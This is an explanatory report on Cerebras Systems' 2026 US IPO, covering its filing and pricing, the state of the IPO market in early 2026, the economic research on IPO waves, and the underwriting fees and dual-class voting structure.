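# The Cerebras IPO filing of April 2026 as a test of demand for AI listings beyond Nvidia

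## The filing and why it was called a test

Cerebras Systems, a company in Sunnyvale, California, makes a very large computer chip for artificial intelligence (AI) and competes with Nvidia, which dominates the AI chip market. On 17 April 2026 it published the documents for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Cerebras (2026) announced that it would list on Nasdaq under the symbol CBRS and had not yet settled the number of shares or their price. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) cited people familiar with the plans who had spoken in March of raising about $2 billion. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026) gave the same figure as an estimate. Four weeks after the filing, Cerebras (2026) reported that it had completed the sale and raised about $6.38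 billion before fees.

New listings had slowed in March and were picking up again when Cerebras filed. Three far larger companies were also moving towards IPOs: SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had merged with his AI company xAI; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Journalists, analysts and investors therefore called the Cerebras listing a test, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

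### What Cerebras sells, and what investors could already buy

Cerebras makes one processor out of a whole silicon wafer, a thin disc that chipmakers normally cut into many separate chips. Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary* gives the processor's size as 58 times that of Nvidia's B200 chip. The company attributes the processor's speed to keeping calculation and memory together on one piece of silicon, so less data has to move between chips. It promotes that speed mainly for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests.

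Cerebras customers can buy whole machines for their own data centres. They can also rent computing power from Cerebras or from a partner's cloud, and pay by the week, by the month or by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. A buyer of the shares therefore gets both a chip designer and a cloud business, so Cerebras is not quite a pure "AI hardware company". Its revenue grew from $24.6 million in 2022 to $510 million in 2025.

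In a survey that Futurum's *Cerebras’ $95B First Day Valuation Sizes Up the 2028 XPU Opportunity* cites, 64% of organisations were using or evaluating Nvidia's AI chips, 38% were considering chips from its rival AMD, and fewer were looking at any others. Futurum, a technology research firm, attributes Nvidia's lead to established software, engineering support and reliable supply, which make switching costly. Nvidia is also the obvious way for investors to bet on AI spending. Those who look elsewhere want either to spread that bet or to back a company that might take business from Nvidia.

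Investors already had many other chip shares to buy. Intel, AMD and the memory maker Micron had each risen more than 80% in a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras prices its shares at $185 ahead of biggest tech IPO* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Chipmaker Cerebras indicated to open about 90% higher in US market debut* (2026) reports that an index of US semiconductor companies had returned more than 107% in a year, against about 26% for the S&P 500. But US exchanges had no company whose whole business rested on a new kind of AI chip. The nearest recent listing was CoreWeave, in March 2025, which rents out computing and does not design chips.

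The Next Web's *Cerebras just had the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake* (2026) called Cerebras the first dedicated AI chip company to list since the generative AI boom began. That is true only if China is excluded, because Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company that designs AI processors, trades in Hong Kong. Such listings were still scarce for investors who buy mainly in New York, and scarcity can raise a share price in a way that reveals little about the product. Saxo's *Cerebras IPO* (2026), a bank's marketing note, compared the buyers to diners who see the last dessert on the menu.

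### How a US IPO works

A company can begin a US IPO confidentially by submitting a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, whose staff review it before investors or competitors can see it. Renaissance Capital dates Cerebras's confidential filing to 22 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Seeks to Raise $3.5 Billion in US IPO* (2026) places it "earlier this year", meaning 2026, but Renaissance is probably right because it gives an exact day.

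Next the company publicly files the registration statement on a form called the S-1, which Cerebras did on 17 April. MicroVentures' *Dissecting Cerebras S-1* (2026) explains that the document discloses the company's business, finances and risks. The part that goes to investors is called the prospectus. The company cannot sell any shares until the registration statement takes legal effect.

The company's managers and the lead underwriters (the banks that run the sale) then present the company to large investors in a roadshow. Cerebras (2026) announced its roadshow on 4 May, offering 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each. Investors place orders, and the banks keep an order book, which records how many shares each investor wants and at what price. If the book fills quickly, the company can try to raise more money. Cerebras' *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), issued on 11 May, raised the offer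 to 30 million shares at $150 to $160 each. A day later, the company was telling investors to expect a price above that range, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Guide IPO Pricing Above Range* (2026).

In the last step of the process, the company and the banks fix a single offer price, and the banks allot shares to chosen investors at that price. The final prospectus, dated 13 May, set it at $185 (Cerebras, 2026). Everyone else had to wait for the first trade on Nasdaq the next day, at $350. The two prices measure different things, because selected investors paid the offer price for 30 million shares at once, while the first market price came from a much smaller number of shares traded among people who had mostly missed out on the allotment.

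### From the first filing to the second

Cerebras first filed publicly for an IPO on 30 September 2024. The filing drew attention because one customer, the Abu Dhabi AI group G42, supplied 87% of revenue, according to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*. G42 also owned a minority stake in Cerebras, which prompted a national security review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. US officials worried that companies in the Middle East could give China access to advanced American AI technology, according to Reuters' *Nvidia rival Cerebras discloses US IPO filing as AI boom drives listings*. The review delayed the offering. Cerebras announced in 2025 that it had obtained clearance, and The Next Web reports that the company had to convert G42's stake into non-voting shares.

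Investors had other doubts at the time. *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (Garfinkle, 2026) lists the company's dependence on few customers, its tie to G42, and chief executive Andrew Feldman's guilty plea in the 2000s over accounting at a previous company. It is hard to know how much any of these would have lowered the offering price, because the first attempt never reached the stage of a roadshow, a price range or an order book.

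In the autumn of 2025, Cerebras instead raised $1.1 billion privately, in a round led by the investment firms Fidelity and Atreides that valued the company at $8.1 billion. Days later, in October, it withdrew the 2024 filing. SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2026) quotes the company's stated reason, which was that the old document "no longer reflected the current state of our business". That is plausible, given how fast revenue was growing, but the new money also gave Cerebras less need to hurry.

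The confidential filing followed in December. In January 2026 Cerebras announced a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion. In February it raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $23 billion, nearly triple its valuation about four months earlier. The investment firm Tiger Global led the round, and AMD, a more established rival of Nvidia than Cerebras, took part. Feldman told Garfinkle that what had changed since 2024 was that Cerebras had bigger customers, more installations and more mature technology.

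Investors in the February round paid $89 a share, according to Axios' *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave* (2026), so even the IPO's first price range, in May, was 29% to 40% higher. Prices per share are safer to compare than total valuations, because published totals count different sets of shares. At the same $185 offer price, Jander (2026), in *Cerebras Shares Soar in Chip IPO*, put the company's value at about $40 billion, while Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy* put it at $56.4 billion. The higher figure most likely includes shares that Cerebras had promised but not yet issued.

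### Test, gauge, signal

Cerebras's listing was called a test before the 2026 filing, in terms that would still have applied in April 2026. When the company filed in 2024, Biswas wrote for Reuters that the listing "will test market appetite for AI-linked stocks". Some investors had by then moved out of technology shares for fear of a bubble.

By then the claims had become more specific. In a Reuters report on 4 May, Wang, Saini and Biswas expected the deal to serve as "a test of investor demand for the broader ecosystem", meaning companies tied directly to building AI infrastructure. In the same story Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at IPOX, a research firm that tracks new listings, called it an "important signal deal for the IPO market". He saw it as a test of whether public investors would fund fast-growing AI infrastructure companies after a soft start to the year. Saxo described a narrower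 test, of demand for AI infrastructure beyond Nvidia's chips. Futurum wrote of a "litmus test" for Wall Street's willingness to fund alternatives to GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells. Futurum's article was written with AI assistance and gets the first day's closing price wrong.

The Next Web (2026), writing on 2 May, had price in mind more than appetite. Several large listings connected with AI had sold below their price ranges in late 2025, and bankers were warning privately that public investors would no longer pay what private investors paid for infrastructure companies without profits. A large Cerebras offering would put that to the test. This is the most exacting of the readings, because it names a price to beat. (Whether Cerebras counted as unprofitable depends on which line of its 2025 accounts one reads.)

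Others were interested in how the Cerebras IPO would affect companies planning to list after it. Rick Heitzmann, a partner at the venture capital firm FirstMark, told The Next Web that the debut would encourage people to say "jump in, the water's warm". Venture investors make much of their money when the companies they own go public, so he was hoping for this as well as predicting it. Nick Smith of Renaissance Capital was less optimistic in Morningstar's report. He thought Cerebras was "getting out while the going is good", before bigger names could overshadow it. Muehlbauer also described a race to finish deals before SpaceX, whose offering might absorb investors' attention and capital. On this view, the timing of the Cerebras IPO reflects caution about how much the market can absorb.

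When Cerebras withdrew its earlier filing in October 2025, Josef Schuster, the chief executive of IPOX, called it a company-specific decision that "does not tell us anything about the state of U.S. IPO sentiment". Seven months later, an IPOX analyst called the listing a signal. The two views can be reconciled, because the withdrawal showed only the preference of managers who had just raised $1.1 billion, while the completed offering showed what many outside investors were prepared to pay. Schuster's caution still partly applies, since investors may have ordered shares for reasons specific to Cerebras, especially its OpenAI contract.

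### The three questions

Three separate questions sit under the word "test", and a good result on one does not settle the others.

The first question is whether investors will buy shares in AI hardware companies other than Nvidia. The rise in AMD, Intel and Micron had already shown that they will, so what remains open is whether they will also buy newly listed companies that depend on AI for their business. The answer is yes if the offer price is above the $89 of the February round and the shares then stay above $185 once the company has reported results and its early holders are free to sell. It is no if the offer price is below $89 or the shares fall below $185 and stay there. Axios expected the early holders' shares to be released in stages up to the end of October 2026, so any answer in May is provisional. The first-day jump is weak evidence either way, since shares in Figma, a design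 software company, also soared at their debut in 2025 and had lost more than 80% by May 2026. A similar reception for a second AI hardware company would considerably strengthen the case for a yes, because that company would not have the same OpenAI contract.

The second question is whether the IPO window had reopened, meaning that investors were again buying enough new listings for companies in general to go public. The Next Web counts 31 technology IPOs in 2025, down from 121 four years earlier. The answer is yes only if more companies list in the months after Cerebras, at prices within or above their ranges, and some of them are outside AI. If others postpone or cut their prices while Cerebras does well, the answer is no. The Next Web thought the window would probably be open for AI companies and doubtful for the rest, which would be only a partial yes. Listings were already recovering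 before 17 April, so a busy summer would not prove that Cerebras had caused it.

The third question is whether the market could absorb much larger AI listings. In mid-May The Next Web put the combined fundraising of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $150 billion, about 27 times the $5.55 billion that Cerebras raised from its 30 million shares. The answer is yes if these companies sell roughly the amount they planned, at or above their price ranges, and their shares hold the offer prices in the following months without other AI shares slumping as investors sell them to raise cash. It is no if the companies postpone, shrink their offerings, accept prices below their last private valuations, or drag down the rest of the sector. The Cerebras IPO affects the answer mostly through investors' mood. Large funds could find $5.55 billion without selling much else, so the deal is poor evidence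 of whether the market could absorb one of $50 billion or more. A bad outcome for Cerebras could matter more than a good one. Axios warned that if its shares fell a long way, individual investors might hesitate to buy into the next big AI IPO.

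## IPO waves and the market in spring 2026

Cerebras published its filing on Friday 17 April 2026, at the end of the busiest week for US IPOs so far that year. Five companies raised $4.5 billion that week, by Renaissance Capital's count, slightly more than IPOs raised in all of February. Three weeks earlier, no company had held a conventional IPO all week. If the IPO window had reopened, it had done so only days before the filing, but Cerebras had been preparing its offering since the previous year.

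### January to April in numbers

Renaissance Capital counted 150 listings that raised $29.6 billion in 2024, and 202 that raised $44 billion in 2025. The firm, which researches new listings and runs a fund that holds them, includes IPOs and direct listings (in which existing shares start trading without a sale of new ones) by companies worth at least $50 million. It leaves out SPACs, which are shell companies that raise money and then look for a private business to merge with.

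Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 1Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) reports that 34 listings raised $9.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *The 1Q26 IPO Market's Law Firm Leaderboard* (2026), which Renaissance Capital published three weeks later, reports 35 listings. Either count is the lowest for any quarter since early 2024. Proceeds were higher than in the first quarter of 2025, when 53 listings raised $8.5 billion.

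The monthly figures below come from Renaissance Capital's *January IPO Market Update*, *February IPO Market Update* and *April IPO Market Update* (all 2026). The March figures are the first-quarter totals minus January and February. The March count is a range because the quarterly total may include February's two direct listings.

| Month, 2026 | IPOs | Money raised | Ten-year average for the month | Average return from the offer price |
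|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | $2.6 billion | 10 IPOs, $3.9 billion | 2.9% |
| February | 13 | $4.4 billion | 13 IPOs, $2.2 billion | 22% |
| March | 11 to 13 | about $2.9 billion | – | – |
| April | 13 | $7.3 billion | 15 IPOs, $3.3 billion | 34% |

Over the four months, companies raised about $17.2 billion in some 50 listings. In April, proceeds rebounded more than the number of IPOs, which was below the April average. Three companies raised 60% of that month's proceeds.

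Other counts are much larger than Renaissance's. PLI's *SEC Publishes Updated Market Statistics* (2026) reports SEC figures of 99 IPOs raising more than $22 billion in the first quarter, up from 84 raising $11.8 billion a year earlier. BNN Bloomberg's *Mega IPOs set to test U.S. market depth despite volatility* (2026) cites data from LSEG, a financial data company, that put US proceeds at more than $23 billion, up 91%. SPACs, which are shell companies, probably account for most of the gap. In January alone, 25 of them raised $5.2 billion, twice what ordinary companies raised. The quarter looks like a boom only when SPACs are included, and otherwise looks like a stalled recovery. Renaissance's narrower count is therefore the better guide to demand for shares in operating companies.

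### The slowdown began with software

Saini and Kalita, in *Nvidia rival Cerebras reveals US IPO filing as AI boom drives listings*, placed the slowdown in March and attributed it to geopolitical tension and a fall in technology shares. The fall in shares came first and was already stopping deals in early February. Investors had begun to fear that AI would let competitors copy what established software companies sell.

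Liftoff Mobile, an advertising software company backed by the investment firm Blackstone, postponed its IPO on 5 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone-Backed Liftoff Postpones IPO on Technology Selloff* (2026). It had hoped to raise up to $762 million. According to IFR, a trade publication on capital markets, Liftoff sought a valuation of 17.6 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. AppLovin, a comparable listed company, traded at 40 times the same measure when the offering began, so Liftoff looked 56% cheaper. AppLovin then fell to 29 times, which cut the discount to 39%. Liftoff was still very profitable, but investors could no longer tell how much a software company was worth.

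Clear Street, a Wall Street broker, planned to raise $1 billion, cut the amount sharply and then postponed the sale a week after Liftoff did. Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Winners & Losers* (2026) attributes this mainly to volatile markets. Half of that year's IPOs were trading below their offer prices, so investors lost little by passing on another. Clear Street's weak fourth quarter also hurt the offering. The Financial Express (2026) also names Agibank, a Brazilian financial technology company, among those that shrank or delayed their offerings in those weeks.

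The war in Iran also disrupted IPO plans. Bloomberg Law's *Middle East Conflict Presses IPO Hopefuls to Get Deals Done* (2026), published on 3 March, reports that after the US and Israeli attack, bankers tried to finish deals that were nearly complete, while companies at an earlier stage were ready to stop. PayPay, a Japanese payments company, went public after a one-day delay. Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* (2026) records that it priced its shares 14% below the middle of its range, and they had gained 32% by the end of that week. In London, the software company Visma postponed an IPO that might have been worth $20 billion.

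By the last full week of March, no company was pricing an IPO. Bill Smith, the chief executive of Renaissance Capital, reported that his firm's index of recently listed companies had fallen 4.7% that week, more than twice as much as the S&P 500. He said investors had become cautious because a run of IPOs had dropped below their offer prices, but he expected new listings to resume fairly quickly once prices settled.

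New filings also fell. ION Analytics' *March filing slowdown opens elusive stage for 2Q IPO candidates* (2026) cites Dealogic data showing fewer US filings in March than in February. Since at least 2015, that had otherwise happened only during the Covid-19 pandemic. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken and the technology company Motive had put off near-term IPO plans, and Cerebras was among the companies on file that were watching conditions closely.

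Software shares fell because investors thought AI would be powerful enough to damage software businesses. The same belief gave them a reason to buy shares in an AI chipmaker. Cerebras's IPO could therefore succeed, as it later did, even if the market remained closed to much of the technology sector.

### What recovered in April

On 13 April, Bloomberg Law's *Wave of $15 Billion US IPOs Runs Headlong Into War’s New Phase* (2026) reported that at least a dozen companies were trying to raise more than $15 billion in the coming weeks, during a fragile ceasefire with Iran. Bankers hoped these sales would clear a path for SpaceX.

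Madison Air, which makes ventilation and air-conditioning equipment, raised $2.2 billion in the week's largest IPO. Arxis, which makes electronics for defence and aerospace, raised $1.1 billion. Kailera, which is developing an obesity drug, raised $625 million, a record for a US biotechnology IPO. Aevex, which makes military drones, and Alamar Biosciences, which sells equipment for detecting proteins, also went public that week. All five priced above the middle of their ranges, and their first-day returns ranged from 18% to 63%.

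The results were more mixed the following week. X-Energy, which designs small nuclear reactors, raised $1 billion at a price 31% above the middle of its range, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* (2026). Elmet, which makes specialised metal parts, also did well. But Yesway, a convenience store chain, priced at the low end of its range, and National Healthcare Properties priced below its range. Renaissance Capital called the IPO window "selective" and saw it as open mainly to power equipment, defence and biotechnology companies.

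None of these nine companies was a software maker or chip designer, but two had links to AI. Madison Air sells cooling equipment to data centres, and Amazon is one of X-Energy's power customers. Investors were thus already buying new listings that stood to gain from AI spending, provided the company was in an older line of business. The Cerebras IPO would test whether they would also buy shares in a company that makes AI computing hardware.

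Filings rose along with prices. Fifteen companies filed publicly in the week of 13 April, five of them SPACs. Two of the other ten were technology companies, Cerebras and Liftoff. Liftoff had abandoned an earlier IPO attempt ten weeks before and was now seeking to raise about $700 million.

### The three giants

Plans for much larger AI listings were under way before Cerebras filed. SpaceX confidentially submitted its draft registration statement at the start of April. Lipschultz and Ludlow (2026) reported in *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals* that the listing was on track for June, might raise $75 billion and could value the company at more than $1.75 trillion. The largest IPO until then, by the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2019, raised $29 billion. SpaceX was considering reserving up to 30% of the shares for small investors, an unusually large proportion.

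How far SpaceX counts as an AI listing is debatable. Its merger with xAI valued the rocket company at $1 trillion and the AI developer at $250 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX registers to take rocket maker public in blockbuster IPO, source says* (2026), so AI made up a fifth of the merged company's value. Its expected share of revenue was much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence forecast nearly $20 billion from rockets and satellites in 2026 and under $1 billion from xAI. Someone who bought the shares mainly for the Starlink satellite internet service would add to the apparent demand for AI listings without having much interest in AI.

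Anthropic's timetable had emerged in March. Bloomberg Law's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) gave October as the earliest month and described early talks with banks. The Information's *Anthropic Discusses Going Public as Soon as the Fourth Quarter* added that bankers competing for the work expected the company to raise more than $60 billion, though such bankers have a reason to name a high figure.

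OpenAI's listing date was the least certain. In January, *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (Nolan, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company was aiming for the fourth quarter, partly to list before Anthropic. By April investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported that a listing was still generally expected in late 2026. But *Why OpenAI IPO may not happen in 2026* (Business Today, 2026) summarised a report by The Information that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had warned colleagues the company might not be ready in time. She was worried about commitments of more than $600 billion for computing over five years, and about the $200 billion or more that OpenAI expected to spend before its cash flow turned positive. By July OpenAI had moved its target to 2027, according to Quartz (2026).

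Market participants disagreed about how these plans would affect the rest of the market. Axios' *Pro Rata* (2026) had said in February that public markets could "probably" absorb three trillion-dollar IPOs, though with some damage elsewhere. Many funds have rules on how much of each sector they may hold, so a fund that has to make room for a giant AI company will tend to sell other technology shares first.

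Matthew Wolfe, who runs technology share offerings at the investment bank William Blair, told ION Analytics that the expected giant listings were already contributing to a widespread delay and that new IPO projects were not starting. Others told the same publication that a SpaceX listing might draw money into related sectors. Phyllis Wang of Goldman Sachs argued in the BNN Bloomberg report that the market could still absorb very large deals. Goldman was in line for a senior role on SpaceX's IPO, so it had an interest in others believing this.

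### Why listings come in waves

Economists have studied IPO waves for half a century. In *"Hot Issue" Markets*, Ibbotson and Jaffe (1975) calculated, month by month, how far new US listings from the 1960s rose in their first month of trading compared with the market. Months with high average returns tended to follow one another, so investors and companies could recognise a hot market while it lasted.

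In *IPO market cycles*, Lowry and Schwert (2002) studied how high first-day returns affect the number of later offerings, using US IPOs from 1985 to 1997 and including companies that filed but later withdrew. After a period of high first-day returns, more companies filed and fewer withdrew. It is not obvious why high returns should attract other issuers, since they mean that the issuer sold its shares for much less than buyers were willing to pay a few hours later.

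Their explanation depends on the registration period, the weeks or months between a company's filing and its pricing. When good news about a sector arrives during that period, banks usually raise the offer price by less than the news would justify, so the shares jump when trading opens. Since several companies are in registration at once, the same news produces high first-day returns for all of them. Private companies that hear the news conclude that investors would now pay more for their shares too, and they file. On this account, the good news causes both the high first-day returns and the new filings, and companies are not drawn to file by underpricing itself.

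*IPO Market Cycles* also reports that the average first-day return when a company files does not predict that company's own first-day return. The large gains of mid-April could therefore help predict how many companies would file next, but not how far Cerebras's shares would jump four weeks later.

One possible source of the news is other offerings. Benveniste, Ljungqvist, Wilhelm and colleagues (2003), in *Evidence of Information Spillovers in the Production of Investment Banking Services*, found that companies attempting an IPO adjust their terms, and decide whether to complete the sale, based on how other recent offerings have fared.

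Nobody knows at first what investors will pay for a new kind of company. To find out, banks use cheap shares to reward investors for researching the company and giving honest opinions. The first company to list pays for this, and similar companies then get the information for free. If each waits for another to go first, none will list. Benveniste and colleagues proposed that banks solve this problem by bringing similar companies to market together and spreading the cost among them. One of their findings supports this. Across all IPOs, first-day returns tend to be higher when there are more offerings, but among simultaneous offerings that share the same uncertainty about value, they tend to be lower.

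In early 2026, Renaissance Capital noticed that many companies with IPO plans were letting others go first. Cerebras was the first of its kind in New York, so it bore the cost of going first. A later AI chip company could see what investors had paid for Cerebras and learn which parts of the business they asked about.

Alternatively, companies may go public in waves because the same conditions affect all of them, even if no information passes between them. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, from *Stock Prices and IPO Waves* (published in revised form in 2005 as *Rational IPO Waves*), the owners of private companies wait to go public until conditions are good enough. A wave can start if investors accept lower returns, which raises share prices; if expected profits rise; or if investors become less certain how profitable new companies will be on average.

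Uncertainty about a company's growth rate can raise its value because growth compounds. If profits are certain to grow by 10% a year for ten years, they will end up at 2.6 times their present size. If they will either stay flat or grow by 20% a year, with equal chances, they will end up at either 1 or 6.2 times their present size, an average of 3.6. The average growth rate is the same in both cases, but expected profits are higher in the uncertain one. Growth is harder to predict for AI companies than for most, and the model implies that a high price for one of them can be rational even if many will disappoint.

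In the model, IPO waves follow high market returns and precede low ones. Pástor and Veronesi found both patterns in US data from 1960 to 2002. The low returns are partly mechanical. If owners go public after prices have risen because investors accept lower returns, investors will on average receive those lower returns.

In a less flattering version of the common-cause account, investors are periodically over-optimistic and companies go public to take advantage. *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991), by the economist Jay Ritter, followed 1,526 companies that went public between 1975 and 1984. Over three years from the first day's close they returned about 34%, against about 62% for similar companies that were already listed. Those that listed in the busiest years did worst. Ritter considered these results consistent with the over-optimism explanation. In both versions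 many companies list at once because prices are high, but only in this one are the buyers making a mistake. Testing which version fits April 2026 will require returns from the following years.

### Telling the explanations apart

Lowry and Schwert's results fit both accounts. They show that information arriving during registration drives the waves, but that information could be the success of another IPO or a rise in the share prices of listed companies. Separating the two requires cases where an IPO went unexpectedly well or badly for reasons unrelated to the rest of the market.

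Cerebras sold its shares while the whole chip sector was rising, so other AI companies would be likely to go ahead with their own offerings whether they were responding to its sale or to market conditions. The two influences would have been easier to separate if Cerebras had lost its OpenAI contract in early May and cancelled its sale while other chip shares kept rising. If other AI companies had then postponed their offerings, the most likely reason would be that they had learned something from Cerebras. If they had carried on, market conditions would look like the stronger influence.

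With many IPOs, a researcher can compare companies by how closely they resemble the one that listed. Aghamolla and Thakor (2022), in *IPO peer effects*, did this for biotechnology, using records of drug development projects to identify private companies working on competing treatments. A company was more likely to go public after a direct competitor had done so, and general hot-market conditions did not explain the difference. This is good evidence that one IPO can influence another, but biotechnology has hundreds of small companies and detailed public records of what each is working on, and AI hardware has neither. The competitors may also have wanted to match the money a rival had raised, which is a different motive from learning what investors will pay.

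For Cerebras, the equivalent comparison would cover companies that were already preparing an IPO when it priced on 13 May. If the Cerebras IPO gave others new information, AI chip and AI cloud companies should have raised their price ranges or brought their dates forward by more than, say, drug developers did. This difference should appear only after 13 May and remain after allowing for the rise in listed chip shares. The result would still be rough because the comparison would include only a handful of companies.

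The filing of 17 April is much weaker evidence than the sale. A filing shows what the company's managers expect and lets competitors see its accounts, but no investor has yet ordered a share. Other chip stocks also rose in the week after the filing. According to Bill Smith, shares in Arm, which designs processors, rose 40.8%, and those of Astera Labs, which makes connecting chips for AI data centres, rose 22.3%. Those gains could have encouraged any AI company that decided to go public at the end of April, whatever it thought of Cerebras.

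Preparation time makes it harder still to credit Cerebras with the listings that followed. Cerebras took nearly five months to go from its confidential filing in December to its first day of trading, so a company that listed in June or July would normally have started work before anyone knew how Cerebras would do. SpaceX had filed confidentially more than two weeks before Cerebras published its documents, and OpenAI and Anthropic had also begun talking to banks by then. The Cerebras IPO could have affected when these companies sold shares and how much they asked for, but it could not have prompted them to consider listing.

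For the spring of 2026 as a whole, the common-cause account explains more. Makers of air-conditioning equipment, military drones and obesity drugs all found eager buyers for their shares in the same week of April, though investors could learn little about the value of one from the IPO of another. Liftoff's IPO also supports this account, since a fall in the share price of a company that was already listed was enough to stop it. The results of other IPOs did have some effect. In February and March, Renaissance Capital twice attributed investors' caution to losses on recent IPOs, but those losses had come largely from the fall in technology shares and the war.

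### Companies choose their moment

Companies go public when they expect to succeed, which limits what a successful IPO can show about the market. If investors are receptive in half of all weeks and companies sell shares only in those weeks, nearly every IPO will go well, and a list of completed deals will not show that investors were unreceptive the rest of the time. April's average return of 34% covers only companies that had judged conditions good enough to proceed, and excludes those Wolfe described, which had not even started.

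Confidential filing hides more of these decisions. Liftoff and Clear Street had announced their offerings, so their retreat was public. A company that submits a confidential draft to the SEC and then decides not to proceed leaves no public record. Cerebras could have waited this way through the spring, and if conditions had stayed as they were in March, outsiders would not have seen a failed test of demand.

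The mix of companies that go public also changes in a boom. In *Cycles in the IPO market*, Yung, Colak and Wang modelled what happens when good investment opportunities become more common. More companies go public and weak ones can list more easily, so the gap in quality between the best and worst new listings widens in ways that buyers cannot see at the time. Their data supported this, as companies that listed in busy periods had more widely scattered returns later on. One strong company's success in a busy spring is therefore a poor guide to how the next company will do, even in the same industry.

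One can allow for some of this by looking at how the price changed after the first range was set. Cerebras and its banks set that range in early May, after April's recovery, so it already reflected their optimism about the market and the company. The later price increases reflect what they learned from investors during the roadshow, so they are better evidence of demand than the fact that the sale went ahead.

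## Underwriters, share classes and other terms of the offering

The registration statement of 17 April gave no price or number of shares, so readers could not work out from it how much Cerebras hoped to raise. The *Dilution* section, which compares the offer price with the value of the company's assets, left both figures blank. In its announcement that day, Cerebras named eleven banks and said it would sell Class A shares. It also warned that the offering might not go ahead.

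The estimate of about $2 billion dates from 6 March, when Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Said to Tap Morgan Stanley for IPO Return* (2026) reported it from unnamed sources. Renaissance Capital gave the same figure six weeks later, with no terms to work from, so the two estimates are probably not independent.

At the $89 a share that investors paid in February, raising $2 billion would have meant selling about 22 million shares. Cerebras eventually sold 34.5 million at $185, raising about $6.4 billion, and the higher price explains more of the increase than the extra shares do. The $2 billion figure is only a rough baseline for measuring demand. People involved in a share sale have some reason to mention a low number first, because a deal that grows looks popular.

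### The banks and their fee

Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Barclays and UBS led the sale. Lead underwriters run the roadshow and the order book, examine the company's disclosures, advise it on price and buy the shares themselves. According to the final prospectus from Cerebras (2026), twelve banks agreed on 13 May to buy the 30 million shares for about $180.65 each and resell them at $185. They had to buy all the shares if they bought any. The risk was limited because the banks had already collected orders when they signed, and they delivered the shares two days later. The four lead banks took 83% of the shares, and Morgan Stanley alone took almost a third.

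The banks bought the shares for $4.3475 a share less than the offer price and kept the difference, 2.35% of the offer price, as their fee. The fee came to $130.4 million on the first 30 million shares and $150 million on all 34.5 million they sold. Banks usually charge 7% on small US IPOs and a lower percentage on larger ones.

A percentage fee gives banks only a weak reason to push for a high price. With a 2.35% fee, each extra dollar on the offer price brought Cerebras about $29 million and all the banks together about $0.7 million. The investors who receive shares are often the banks' regular clients and want to pay less, and a bank that sets the price too high may be left with shares it cannot sell. The offer price is therefore more likely to be below what investors would have paid than above it.

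Nine banks with a role in the IPO, or their affiliates, were also lenders to Cerebras. On 14 April, three days before the public filing, the company signed a credit agreement for up to $250 million, which it could at first use only for guarantees to data centre landlords and developers. After the IPO, once Cerebras met certain financial conditions, the limit would rise to as much as $850 million, for general use. The lenders included all four lead banks, as well as Crédit Agricole, MUFG and First Citizens, the three banks added to the IPO list between the April announcement and the launch announcement on 4 May. Banks often lend in the hope of winning better-paid work on share sales. The timing fits that practice but does not prove that the loans won any bank a role in the IPO.

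A bank that has lent money to a company benefits when the company sells shares, because the new cash makes the loan safer. The bank could therefore be less critical when it examines the company on investors' behalf. The conflict looks small here because Cerebras had to back its obligations under the agreement with cash before the IPO, and it did not set aside any of the proceeds to repay the banks.

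Some of the underwriters also had a right of first refusal to lead any further share sale by Cerebras through September 2026. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, values this right at 1% of the offering's proceeds, or $55.5 million. The banks may publish research recommending the shares they have just sold, so those recommendations deserve less weight than independent ones.

### One vote against twenty

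Buyers in the IPO received Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Existing investors' shares became Class B shares, which carry 20 votes each. Class N shares carry no vote. *Description of Capital Stock*, another part of the April registration statement, set out this structure but left the number of existing shares blank. The table below shows the share counts at the IPO (before the banks bought extra shares) and five weeks later. The June counts come from Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first quarterly report as a public company.

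| Class | Shares at the IPO | Part of all shares | Part of all votes | Shares on 17 June | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000,000 | 13.9% | 0.8% | 92,130,188 | 40.7% | 3.4% |
| B | 185,110,345 | 86.1% | 99.2% | 130,720,379 | 57.7% | 96.6% |
| N | 0 | 0% | 0% | 3,682,000 | 1.6% | 0% |

At the IPO, Class A shares carried 30 million votes in total, while the 185,110,345 Class B shares carried 20 votes each, or about 3.7 billion. New buyers paid $5.55 billion for 14% of the company and 0.8% of the votes.

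The prospectus also gives Class B's holding as 85.3% of the shares, based on share counts from 31 March 2026 instead of 31 December 2025. By March, Cerebras had issued about 2 million Class N shares, which add to the share total but carry no votes. Class B's voting power rounds to 99.2% on either date.

Cerebras can use Class N to give large customers shares without a say in how the company is run. The warrants it granted to OpenAI and Amazon are for Class N shares, which generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them.

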